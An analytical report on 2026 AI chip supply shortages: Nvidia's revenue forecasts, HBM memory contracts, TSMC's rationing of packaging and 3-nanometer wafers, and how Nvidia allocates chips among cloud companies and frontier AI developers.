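In August 2026 Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, the year ending in January 2028. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, called this "a supply-constrained outlook" in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) and expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that year. Even so, the forecast was above the 44% growth analysts had expected, according to Fortune (2026).

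Kress also said that customers' forecasts pointed to "our growth doubling next year". Analysts on the call understood her to mean that revenue would double, which is growth of 100%, although taken literally her words mean that the growth rate would double. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered the analysts on the basis of their reading. If they were right, Nvidia expected to be able to fill about 85% of the orders its customers wanted to place, measured in dollars. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) puts the unmet demand at more than $100 billion. Analysts expected revenue of $411 billion for the current fiscal year, and the difference between 70% and 100% growth from that base is about $123 billion.

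The transcript doesn't support Martin's description of memory as the biggest supply constraint that Nvidia cited. When an analyst asked Huang to rank constraints such as data center power, DRAM and wafers, he declined, saying that "our entire supply chain is challenged". Kress spoke of memory mainly as a cost. She said that prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would go higher, which would reduce the company's gross margin from 75% to between 71% and 72% in the last quarter of the fiscal year. Five months earlier, Chiam and colleagues had named TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers as one of the biggest constraints, perhaps the biggest, followed by memory. Memory clearly contributed to the shortfall, but Nvidia's disclosures don't show how much.

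Nvidia's next results were stronger, with revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October, up 103% from a year earlier. The company also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 to 75%, as Wheatley reported in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (2026). On December 1 Kress repeated the forecast and said that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026).

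These forecasts describe revenue, which can rise much faster than the number of chips. Nvidia was due to raise prices at the start of fiscal 2028, partly to cover the cost of memory. It also expected to earn about $40 billion from each gigawatt of data centers built with its Rubin systems, compared with $25 billion for Blackwell. If its sales switched completely from Blackwell to Rubin, 75% more revenue would correspond to only about 9% more gigawatts. The real switch is more gradual, and each gigawatt of Rubin does far more work, so the forecast is a poor guide to how much compute customers will receive.

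Higher memory prices raise costs for all the developers, whichever chips they use. Nvidia passes the increase on to its customers, and companies that design their own chips pay more for the memory in them. The developers that earn the most from each chip can most easily afford the increase.

### Which developers have memory behind them

SK hynix says its 14 long-term customers include large global cloud providers. Samsung's potential customers include cloud companies, server makers and chip designers, according to *삼성 "메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (김, 2026). Neither company names the contract holders in its published statements, so outsiders can link only a few buyers to particular supplies.

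Kress said Nvidia had long-standing relationships with all three memory makers, and later added that its supply agreements ran through the end of the decade, as Kerravala reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026). These agreements, part of $390 billion in supply commitments, cover other components as well as memory. They help OpenAI, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, which rely mainly on Nvidia chips, and Anthropic for the part of its compute that runs on them. They don't give any of these developers an advantage over the others, because all of them depend on the same supply and Nvidia decides how to divide it.

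SK hynix announced partnerships in 2025 to supply memory to Broadcom and OpenAI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *SK hynix posts record US$7.9bil profit on AI-driven chip boom* (2025). Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs, which DeepMind and Anthropic both use, so a secure supply of HBM for Broadcom would benefit both developers. OpenAI is the only frontier developer known to have dealt directly with a memory maker. It is designing its own chip, which would need HBM as well as TSMC or another manufacturer to make and package the processors.

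The memory supply for Amazon's Trainium chips is less clear. Amazon may well be one of SK hynix's unnamed cloud customers, but neither company has publicly confirmed it. Anthropic has the most at stake because it relies heavily on Trainium, but it also uses chips from other suppliers, so a memory shortage at one chip designer would hurt it less than it would hurt a developer with a single source. AMD needs HBM as much as the others do, and its contracts are no better known than Amazon's.

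Long-term agreements that include deposits favor buyers with plenty of cash or good credit. Google and Meta can fund five-year purchase commitments with profits from their other businesses. This is harder for OpenAI and Anthropic because frontier labs are growing faster than their finances can support, as Kress told investors. The two labs mostly get their memory indirectly, inside chips that cloud companies order, so whether they have enough compute in 2028 depends partly on what those companies agreed to buy in 2026.

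During a shortage, a contract can greatly increase the share of an order that a buyer receives. Suppose buyers ask a memory maker for 200 units, but it can produce only 100, and contracts cover 50 of those. The contract holders get all 50 of their units. The other buyers asked for 150 units and share the remaining 50, so on average they get a third of what they asked for. SK hynix's situation looked similar in October 2026, when requests for HBM were more than twice what it could supply and long-term agreements covered more than half its capacity.

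The real gap is probably smaller. SK hynix's agreements cover other memory as well as HBM, and buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to request too much or to ask several makers at once. Nvidia, the largest chip designer, estimated that it could fill about 85% of demand, which suggests a much milder shortage for it and its customers.

Smaller buyers seem to have fared worse. A manager at a large reseller told Martin that businesses might wait eight to 12 months for their own AI servers. The frontier developers, by contrast, get nearly all their chips from the four designers that bought most of the world's HBM in 2025. So far, the shortage has separated those four designers from everyone else more than it has separated the developers from one another.

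The shortage makes the division of HBM among developers hard to change for 2027. A developer whose revenue surged in late 2026 could not have more HBM made for it the next year, even at a higher price, because Samsung and SK hynix had already promised theirs to others. It could only try to buy chips that its suppliers had ordered without a committed buyer, or rent chips that another company already had. This protects rivals from being suddenly outbid, but it doesn't make them equal, because it keeps developers roughly where the purchase plans of mid-2026 put them. That favors developers whose suppliers planned for the most growth.

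Competition between AI developers could become more direct if long-term agreements spread beyond AI. Samsung says makers of phones, cars and network equipment now want such agreements too. AI chip designers have expanded partly by taking wafers away from products like these. If the makers of those products secure memory for years ahead, a designer that wants more HBM will more often have to take it from another AI chip designer.

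## TSMC's rationing of chip packaging and advanced wafers

A chip designer that has secured its memory still needs wafers and packaging from TSMC, which can't meet demand for either. TSMC has raised prices much less than the memory makers have, so its prices do little to reduce demand. TSMC's decisions about whom to supply therefore largely determine how many chips each designer can sell in a given year.

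### Why packaging ran short before wafers

TSMC's CoWoS process has four steps:

1. TSMC makes the interposers, or wiring sheets, many to a wafer.
2. It places the processor dies and HBM stacks on each interposer and bonds them to it with tiny bumps of solder.
3. It seals the gaps with a molding compound, grinds down the back of the wafer to expose the vertical connections, and cuts the wafer into separate packages.
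4. It mounts each package on a substrate, which spreads the connections far enough apart for a circuit board.

The industry measures CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers per month. By area alone, a standard wafer fits at most 26 interposers of 2,700 square millimeters. TSMC now makes packages about five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and a wafer fits at most 16 of those. TSMC is developing packages nine and 14 times that area, as 张 reports in *台积电法说会*, an account of the company's October 2026 earnings call. Larger packages hold more processor dies and memory, so the number of wafers is a better guide to the compute produced than the number of chips.

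Packaging ran short first because hardly anyone outside AI used it. Processors for phones and laptops need advanced logic dies but not CoWoS. Packaging was also a small part of TSMC's business. The company's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said on its January 2026 earnings call that advanced packaging brought in about 8% of revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025.

This explains the contrast Epoch AI found for 2025, when the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. To make twice as many chips that year, they would have needed about 24% of the logic dies and more than 180% of the CoWoS capacity.

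### How Epoch AI estimated the shares

Epoch AI inferred the number of chips each designer shipped, mostly from revenue and estimated prices. It multiplied these numbers by the logic wafers, memory and packaging each chip needs, allowing for defects. For Nvidia and AMD, it added the chips and parts they held in stock. It then divided the results by the world supply of each input over the months when factories would have been making parts for 2025's chips.

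| Input | Estimated world supply for 2025's chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic dies (3 to 5 nanometers) | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | TSMC's revenue and estimated wafer prices, scaled up to include other makers |
| HBM | About $31.6 billion | Micron's estimates of the market's size |
| CoWoS | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | Year-end capacity figures from SemiWiki and TrendForce |

The packaging share depends on Epoch AI's estimate of TSMC's capacity, which TSMC doesn't publish. If the true capacity were 10% higher than estimated, a share of 90% would fall to 82%. Epoch AI also probably understates how much packaging Google and Amazon used, since it didn't account for their unfinished chips and spare parts.

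These errors are too small to close the gap between 90% and 12%. But the gap alone doesn't prove that packaging was the bottleneck, because AI chips would use most CoWoS capacity even during a glut. Showing a shortage also requires evidence that designers wanted more packaging than they could get, and TSMC's executives have repeatedly confirmed this.

The 12% figure is also an average over several manufacturing processes. Most AI chips in 2025 used TSMC's 4- and 5-nanometer processes, while phones and computers took most of the 3-nanometer wafers. There was much less spare capacity at 3 nanometers once the AI chip designers all moved there.

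### Packaging capacity and Nvidia's share

TSMC's packaging capacity grew about ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026, judging by these outside estimates:

| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Benchmarks used by Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Benchmarks used by Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Benchmarks used by Epoch AI |
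| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | Press estimate |
| 2027 | 170,000 to at least 200,000 | Broker's forecast and market talk |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Press report of TSMC's plans |

The 2026 figure comes from a Taiwanese newspaper report summarized in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). For the end of 2027, the brokerage KGI (2026) forecast 170,000 wafers a month, with most of the increase coming in the second half of the year. KGI said a lack of land, trained staff and cleanroom space was holding TSMC back. The higher figure is market talk reported in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). The plan for 2028 appears in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes another Taiwanese report. TSMC has forecast only a growth rate, of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19-fold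 over five years.

Forecasts of packaging shortages have been unreliable. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, reported that a shortage in 2026 was fairly unlikely, because American export restrictions would reduce sales to China while packaging companies were expanding. Demand then outgrew capacity, even though capacity grew quickly.

Nvidia has booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity for both 2026 and 2027, according to a trade-press estimate based on equipment suppliers and order trends (DIGITIMES, *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*). *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, by Zuhair, gives the underlying figure for 2026 as 800,000 to 850,000 wafers, with Broadcom and AMD next in line. If TSMC's capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month over the year, it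 could package about 1.2 million wafers, and Nvidia's bookings would be roughly two-thirds of that. The estimate is therefore plausible, although Nvidia may not receive everything it booked.

Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity may fall in 2027. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expected AMD to use more CoWoS capacity as AI agents increased demand for general-purpose processors (CPUs). KGI expected Nvidia, Broadcom and MediaTek to get more capacity. The forecasts are compatible because Nvidia can receive more wafers while its share of a growing total shrinks.

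### The shortage spreads to 3-nanometer wafers

In 2026 the main AI chip designers were all using TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Google and AMD already used it, and that year Nvidia adopted it for Rubin and Amazon for Trainium3. The CPUs and networking chips in Nvidia's new cabinets need the same wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

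TSMC was slow to prepare for this increase. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's annual capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Like the memory makers, the company then lacked the cleanroom space for more machines. Chiam and colleagues expected it to run its 3-nanometer lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026 and still fall short of demand for two years.

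In 2026 AI chip designers could still get wafers that would otherwise go into phones. Phone makers were due to use 437,000 3-nanometer wafers that year. According to the same analysis, moving a quarter of these to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, if there was enough memory and packaging.

AI chip designers will have much less room to gain 3-nanometer wafers from TSMC's other customers in 2027. When AI accounts for 60% of output, taking all of those customers' wafers would increase AI chip designers' supply by about two-thirds. At 86%, it would increase their supply by only 16%. Beyond that, one AI chip designer can get more wafers only if TSMC makes more or another AI chip designer gets fewer.

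Newer processes relieve some of this pressure. Phone makers are moving to 2-nanometer chips, and AMD uses the 2-nanometer process for part of its MI400. TSMC expects its yearly 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027. But that process was also in short supply by September 2026, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

It is harder to say whether wafers or packaging limited production more during 2026. Chiam and colleagues thought in March that wafers had become the main limit and that the packaging shortage was easing. The investors TrendForce cited in June expected the packaging shortfall to narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of the year. In July, however, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).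 On the same call, an analyst suggested that demand for wafers at 3 nanometers and below exceeded supply by 30 to 50%. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big".

The shortages of packaging and advanced wafers may last together because TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the wafers it expects to make. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines without dies to package.

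### How TSMC decides whom to supply

TSMC can't fill every order, so it has to divide its output among customers. In July Wei said that TSMC was working with them to allocate wafers among GPUs, other AI chips and CPUs. In April he had told analysts, "We do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers," according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Chiam and colleagues, however, call TSMC a "kingmaker" among the companies competing for 3-nanometer wafers.

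TSMC limits how far designers can outbid one another. Wei said the company would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because customers couldn't survive it. TSMC's gross margin was about 68%, and he joked that he envied a memory company's 86%. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply chain sources who said TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly by October. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relays an unconfirmed report from that month that CoWoS prices could rise by up to 20%. An increase of that size probably wouldn't reduce AI chip designers' orders much.

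Large orders seem to help customers get capacity. Chiam and colleagues say that AI customers get clear priority over makers of consumer electronics, because their big dies and complicated packages bring in more revenue and AI developers have made multi-year commitments to buy compute. Chen's sources said in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced wafers and packaging. A large customer may also persuade TSMC to expand. According to a Morgan Stanley note, reposted by iTiger as *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*, TSMC decided to add monthly capacity for 20,000 3-nanometer wafers after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Taiwan to secure capacity for Rubin, though this doesn't prove that the visit caused the decision.

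Customers that have worked with TSMC for years have an advantage over new ones. Wei said that developing a process and bringing it to high-volume production takes more than five years, during which TSMC learns its customers' product plans. A designer needs two to three years to make full use of an advanced process, and another one to two years to increase production. A developer that starts designing its own chip during a shortage therefore can't quickly get the position with TSMC that Nvidia or Google already has.

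TSMC also judges whether orders reflect real needs. Wei said he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because ambitious chief executives all expect to grow. He has spoken directly to the cloud companies that buy his customers' chips and looked at their finances. TSMC checks the progress of their data centers, down to the buildings and racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage. By October it was sending its own staff to inspect construction and power supply in the United States. TSMC describes these checks as part of its capacity planning. If it also uses the checks to divide up scarce wafers, developers whose cloud suppliers have sites ready have an advantage.

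There is little evidence on prepayment. Nvidia says it pays deposits to secure supply, but TSMC's executives didn't mention customer prepayments on their April or July calls. TSMC had $110 billion in cash and securities in mid-2026, so it hardly needs customers' money to build factories. A deposit would be more useful to it as proof that the customer will take the chips.

TSMC would have good reason to avoid relying too heavily on Nvidia, since a supplier with several strong customers can bargain better with each of them. But when an analyst asked in July about its growing dependence on a few buyers, Wei replied that "that's not our concern" and that many new companies were entering AI. Some reported changes in allocation would fit a policy of spreading supply, but order growth explains them without any deliberate effort to limit Nvidia. Chen reported in September that Amazon's chip unit,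 Annapurna, had received more 3-nanometer capacity, and AMD may gain packaging capacity in 2027. Amazon had also sent more chip designs to production, and AMD had more demand for its CPUs.

### When more capacity arrives

Other companies can add packaging sooner than TSMC can add wafers.

| Source | What it adds | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside packagers such as ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor | An estimated 50,000–60,000 wafers of packaging a month | 2026 |
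| Intel's EMIB process | An alternative to CoWoS | Adoption under way |
| TSMC's new factories in Tainan, Taiwan | 3-nanometer wafers | First half of 2027 and first half of 2028 |
| TSMC's second Arizona factory | 3-nanometer wafers | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC's second factory in Japan | 3-nanometer wafers | 2028 |
| TSMC's packaging plants in Arizona | Advanced packaging | No firm date |

The dates for the wafer factories are for the start of volume production, not full output. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometer machines to make 3-nanometer wafers.

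Outside packagers already handle some of the overflow. For example, Nvidia used Amkor to package H200 chips for China. With the capacity that outside companies add, the industry's total could approach 200,000 wafers a month in 2026, according to TrendForce.

Intel's process connects dies through small silicon bridges set into the substrate, so it needs no full-size interposer. Google is adopting it for TPUs and Amazon for Trainium chips, to different degrees. Wei welcomed the competition, because a customer that can get its dies packaged elsewhere can buy more wafers from TSMC. But Intel's packaging can't raise the number of finished chips once TSMC has no more wafers to sell.

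In January 2026, TSMC was still seeking permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona. In July it announced that it would invest a further $100 billion there in wafer and packaging factories, but Wei gave no firm schedule. If the packaging plant takes two to three years to build, like TSMC's other factories, it is unlikely to add capacity before 2028 or 2029. Even for a new packaging line in an existing building, machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive after they are ordered.

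TSMC is also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any factory it used. A deal could eventually matter to SpaceXAI, another of Musk's companies, but it would not increase the supply of chips in 2027. TSMC expects supply that year to be even tighter than in 2026, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026).

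### What rationing does to the developers

TSMC divides its capacity among chip designers, so its decisions affect AI developers in groups, depending on whose chips they use. They affect OpenAI, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI through Nvidia, DeepMind through Google, and Anthropic through several designers.

Even if TSMC's total packaging capacity is fixed, a small change in its allocation can greatly change how many chips one group of developers gets relative to another. Suppose Nvidia gets 60 of every 100 units of packaging and Google gets 15. If TSMC moves 5 units from Nvidia to Google, Nvidia loses about 8% of its supply and Google gains a third. If each developer's share of its designer's chips stays the same, DeepMind's new deliveries rise by about 45% relative to OpenAI's. Anthropic also gains through the TPUs it rents.

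Even so, TSMC's choices probably explain only part of the differences so far. In 2025, when packaging was very scarce, the three developers that relied mainly on Nvidia depended on the same TSMC allocation, yet their estimated growth ranged from 3.1-fold to 4.5-fold. DeepMind's growth fell within that range. Only Anthropic's exceeded it, and having several suppliers may have helped.

Rationing does make sudden changes in the ranking less likely. Because TSMC plans years ahead and limits its price increases, a chip designer can't simply buy up the others' wafers when its customers suddenly have more money. As with HBM, this tends to preserve the shares designers planned for, equal or not. For OpenAI, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, TSMC's decisions mainly determine the total supply they compete for, and Nvidia decides how to divide it.

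## How Nvidia decides who gets its chips

Nvidia divides its output mostly among cloud companies and server makers, and its choices heavily affect how fast OpenAI, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI grow relative to one another. Nvidia has not published its latest requirements for an allocation, so outsiders rely mainly on press reports, executives' remarks and the company's accounts.

### From forecast to delivery

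Nvidia bases its plans on its customers' forecasts, but customers that fear a shortage may ask for more chips than they need. Nvidia therefore needs some evidence that a customer can use the chips.

The most detailed account of how it gets that evidence concerns neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that specialize in renting out AI chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, summarizes reporting by the technology news outlet The Information:

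1. The neocloud gives Nvidia a list of its customers and the capacity each one needs.
2. Nvidia decides how many chips to allocate to it.
3. If the data center meant for the chips falls behind schedule, Nvidia can take them back.

Nvidia declined to comment, and Faisal cites no case in which it has reclaimed chips. Even so, the power to reclaim them would make construction delays much more damaging. Suppose two cloud companies are each due 100,000 chips to rent to rival developers, and one company's building is six months late. If the late company keeps its chips, its developer catches up after six months. If Nvidia gives them to the other company, one developer has 200,000 new chips and its rival has to wait for a later batch.

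The customer lists also give Nvidia more influence over developers. A cloud company normally chooses which developers to serve with its chips. If Nvidia knows the end users in advance, it could favor one developer over another when it divides chips among clouds.

Export controls seem to be the main reason for the lists. In mid-November the US Commerce Department restricted renting advanced chips in overseas data centers to Chinese companies. Nvidia had already said it would not supply customers that rent more than half of their GPU capacity to Chinese firms. Some of its resellers went further and refused to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A buyer may therefore have to meet the reseller's conditions as well as Nvidia's.

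Server makers affect how long buyers wait. A sales executive at a systems integrator told Martin that Dell and MSI were quoting 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro could ship certain models in about two weeks because it had bought stock in advance at its own risk. Such stock helps a company that needs a few servers quickly, but it probably makes little difference to a frontier developer, whose cloud providers order far more than a server maker is likely to keep.

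Nvidia also has to decide how many chips to keep for its own research. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a large part of that research, said his teams couldn't get enough GPUs and that Huang would tell him, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." Goldman adds in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (2026) that Nvidia builds its own AI models to encourage use of its hardware, without trying to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic. Nvidia therefore has less reason than Google, which owns a frontier lab, to hold chips back from developers.

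### Huang's control and his brief departure

As chief executive, Huang has always closely watched how Nvidia divides its chips among its cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. This fits the account of his management in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, where Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) write that he has about 60 direct reports and makes all the big decisions. They also doubt that any likely successor could manage the supply chain as well. They describe his general management style but not how he settles particular allocations.

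Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, and Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, according to Martin's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (2026). In Nvidia's announcement, the chair of the board said he expected customer commitments to continue without interruption.

*'I can't wait to get back to work'* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that the board ruled out Huang's return on November 17 but voted unanimously to reinstate him six days later. The board said that input from senior US government officials had made it confident his return posed no national security risk. Kress went back to being only chief financial officer.

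Huang is therefore presumably in charge of allocation again. His 11-day absence was too short to show how Nvidia would divide its chips without him, because customers had placed the orders due in that period long before. The new checks on neoclouds became public after his return, but they followed a government rule that came out while Kress was in charge, so they are poor evidence of a difference between Huang and Kress.

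Some changes Nvidia made in November may limit Huang's discretion. The company has set up a committee of independent directors to oversee trade compliance and national security risks, and it is looking for its first chief compliance officer. The board is also still investigating Huang. These measures apply most directly to sales that might benefit Chinese companies, and less to how Nvidia chooses between American developers.

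Kress has more influence over financing. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress Named Interim CEO After Challenging Huang* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people who said she had resisted Huang's riskier investments. It also reports that Nvidia cut its proposed support for an OpenAI data center project in Ohio from $250 billion to $120 billion. A developer's access to Nvidia's chips may therefore depend both on Huang's view of who should get them and on how much financial risk Kress and the board will accept for that developer.

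### Why Nvidia gains from having many customers

A dominant supplier usually does better with several competing customers than with one very large one. A simple bargaining example shows why this advantage exists and that it depends on scarcity.

Suppose Nvidia can make 100 systems and customers want 120 in total. Each system costs $10 million to make and is worth $50 million to any customer, so each sale creates $40 million of value for Nvidia and the customer to share. A customer's bargaining power depends on what Nvidia would lose if that customer walked away, so assume each customer keeps half of the value its own deal adds.

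With two customers, each wants 60 systems and gets 50. If one walks away, the other takes 60 and Nvidia is left with 40 unsold. Each deal therefore adds 40 × $40 million, or $1.6 billion. The customer keeps half of that, $800 million, which is $16 million for each of its 50 systems. It pays $50 million minus $16 million, or $34 million per system. The same method gives these results:

| Number of customers | Systems left unsold if one walks away | Price per system | Nvidia's total profit |
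|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $30 million | $2.0 billion |
| 2 | 40 | $34 million | $2.4 billion |
| 5 | 4 | $46 million | $3.6 billion |

Going from one customer to two doesn't help Nvidia much, because each of the two is still too large to replace. If Nvidia had five customers and one left, the other four would buy nearly all the chips that customer would have bought.

A single customer that could use its own chips would pay even less. If those chips gave it a net benefit of $20 million for each Nvidia system they replaced, it would pay Nvidia at most $30 million per system. That would leave only $20 million per system for the two sides to share, and the price would fall to $20 million.

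Without a shortage, the number of customers doesn't affect the price in this example. If customers want only 80 systems in total, no one else will buy the systems that a customer turns down. Each deal then adds the full $40 million per system, and the price per system is $30 million with one, two or five customers. Nvidia therefore gains from new customers mainly when they push total demand above what it can make. As its supply grows, it needs more demand to keep the same bargaining power.

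Nvidia seemed to be in a strong position in August 2026. If it could fill only about 85% of the next year's demand, it could lose any customer that accounted for up to 15% of that demand and still sell everything it made. The five largest hyperscalers average about 10% of its data center revenue each, so no single one would have much power over Nvidia unless it bought much more than the average or customers had greatly exaggerated their forecasts.

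Nvidia has an interest in having many customers, but not necessarily many frontier developers. If ten clouds rented their chips to OpenAI, Nvidia would have ten buyers, but their orders would all rise and fall with OpenAI's demand. OpenAI could also make the clouds compete on price, leaving them less money for chips. Nvidia therefore has some reason to want several strong developers, but it could also do well from one dominant developer and many ordinary businesses that use AI.

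### Stakes, guarantees and smaller clouds

Nvidia has invested in several competing AI developers, which is consistent with an interest in keeping many of them in business. In late 2025 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as those systems went into use. It also announced an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic and has put money into xAI, now SpaceXAI.

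The announced amounts are much larger than what Nvidia had paid by then. According to its annual report, Nvidia invested a total of $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, so OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together received at most that much from it that year. Its holdings in unlisted companies rose from $22.3 billion in January 2026 to $43.4 billion within months, although part of the increase may reflect higher valuations.

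Nvidia's investment in Anthropic is the best evidence that it tries to win over users of rival chips, since Anthropic relies heavily on chips from Amazon and Google. Nvidia said Anthropic was expanding its Claude models on Microsoft's cloud, using Nvidia systems. The investment thus supported a competitor of Nvidia's largest known end user, OpenAI, and brought Nvidia business that might otherwise have gone to Amazon or Google.

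Nvidia also supports its customers through guarantees and promises to buy computing capacity. These commitments can be worth much more than its investments, but Nvidia may never pay out much of the money.

| Kind of support | Amount | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Investments in private companies and funds | $17.5 billion in fiscal 2026 | Money already paid |
| Agreements with cloud companies | $29 billion in July 2026 | Payments under contract |
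| Possible purchases from neoclouds | Up to $32 billion | Takes effect only if the neocloud meets conditions |
| Credit support for OpenAI's Ohio campus | Up to $105 billion in July 2026 | Nvidia takes on part of the financial risk |

GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* is the source of the figures for cloud agreements and the Ohio campus. Faisal writes that the purchases from neoclouds depend on the neoclouds securing financing, installing the equipment and winning Nvidia's approval. A separate plan to finance up to $500 billion of chip purchases had reportedly produced no completed deal by mid-November.

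The Ohio campus is the strongest evidence against the idea that Nvidia's support keeps developers level. If spent entirely on Rubin systems, at about $40 billion per gigawatt, $105 billion would buy about 2.6 gigawatts, more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. A guarantee of that size lets OpenAI or its partners borrow on better terms than they could get alone. Google and Meta can finance similar projects themselves, so the support may help OpenAI keep up with them, but it also puts smaller developers further behind.

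Support for neoclouds more clearly widens Nvidia's market. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for firms that expand its market beyond the tech giants. Neoclouds don't design their own chips and buy most of their GPUs from Nvidia, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft all have in-house chips. In the bargaining example, neoclouds would be the extra customers that buy the chips a departing giant no longer takes.

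*Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia's prices had driven even large cloud companies to look for alternatives just as a large new supply of wafers and memory was about to arrive. Huang reportedly responded by financing more of the smaller cloud companies and data center developers, which could buy the additional chips.

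The reported facts don't establish some commentators' suggestion that Nvidia created an artificial shortage to keep prices high. Nvidia was spending heavily to increase production, and its suppliers independently described severe shortages. But Nvidia's claim that demand exceeds supply needs qualification because, according to the report, some of that demand comes from customers that could not buy without Nvidia's help. If Nvidia stopped supporting them, the shortage would be smaller and its large customers would have more bargaining power.

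### Signs of weaker demand in late 2026

By late November sellers were struggling to find buyers for some Nvidia servers, and rental prices were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. The new export rule explains at least part of this. Faisal reports that thousands of B300 GPUs bought for data centers that served Chinese customers had come up for resale. The hourly rent for a B300 fell by about 7% in a month, to $7.19.

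The investment bank Jefferies estimated the rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. If customers still wanted enough chips to double Nvidia's revenue, unmet demand was about $100 billion even after Nvidia raised its forecast in November. Losing the Chinese-linked orders would then remove roughly half of that unmet demand, and Nvidia could sell the chips to other customers. But this calculation depends on customers' forecasts from before rents started to fall.

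The neoclouds are vulnerable. Between November 13 and the end of the month, Nebius shares fell 26.7% and CoreWeave shares fell 19.9%. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes investors' worries about the neoclouds' debts and discusses how many of these companies Nvidia can support. Kress told investors on November 17 that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support.

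If several neoclouds failed, their data centers would probably pass to stronger companies, and Nvidia would depend more on the few very large companies that also make their own chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all rent from CoreWeave, but Meta owns most of its chips and would find it easier to replace lost capacity.

### Whether Nvidia rewards loyalty

Nvidia has a motive to favor customers that don't use rival chips. Le Fil IA's *Nvidia garde la main sur l'attribution de ses puces aux clouds d'IA* (2026), a short summary of The Information's reporting, says that as fears of a glut grow, Huang has to preserve clouds that are loyal to Nvidia rather than to AMD or Google's TPUs. During a shortage, Nvidia could favor a cloud that buys nothing from AMD by delivering its chips sooner, without offering a discount.

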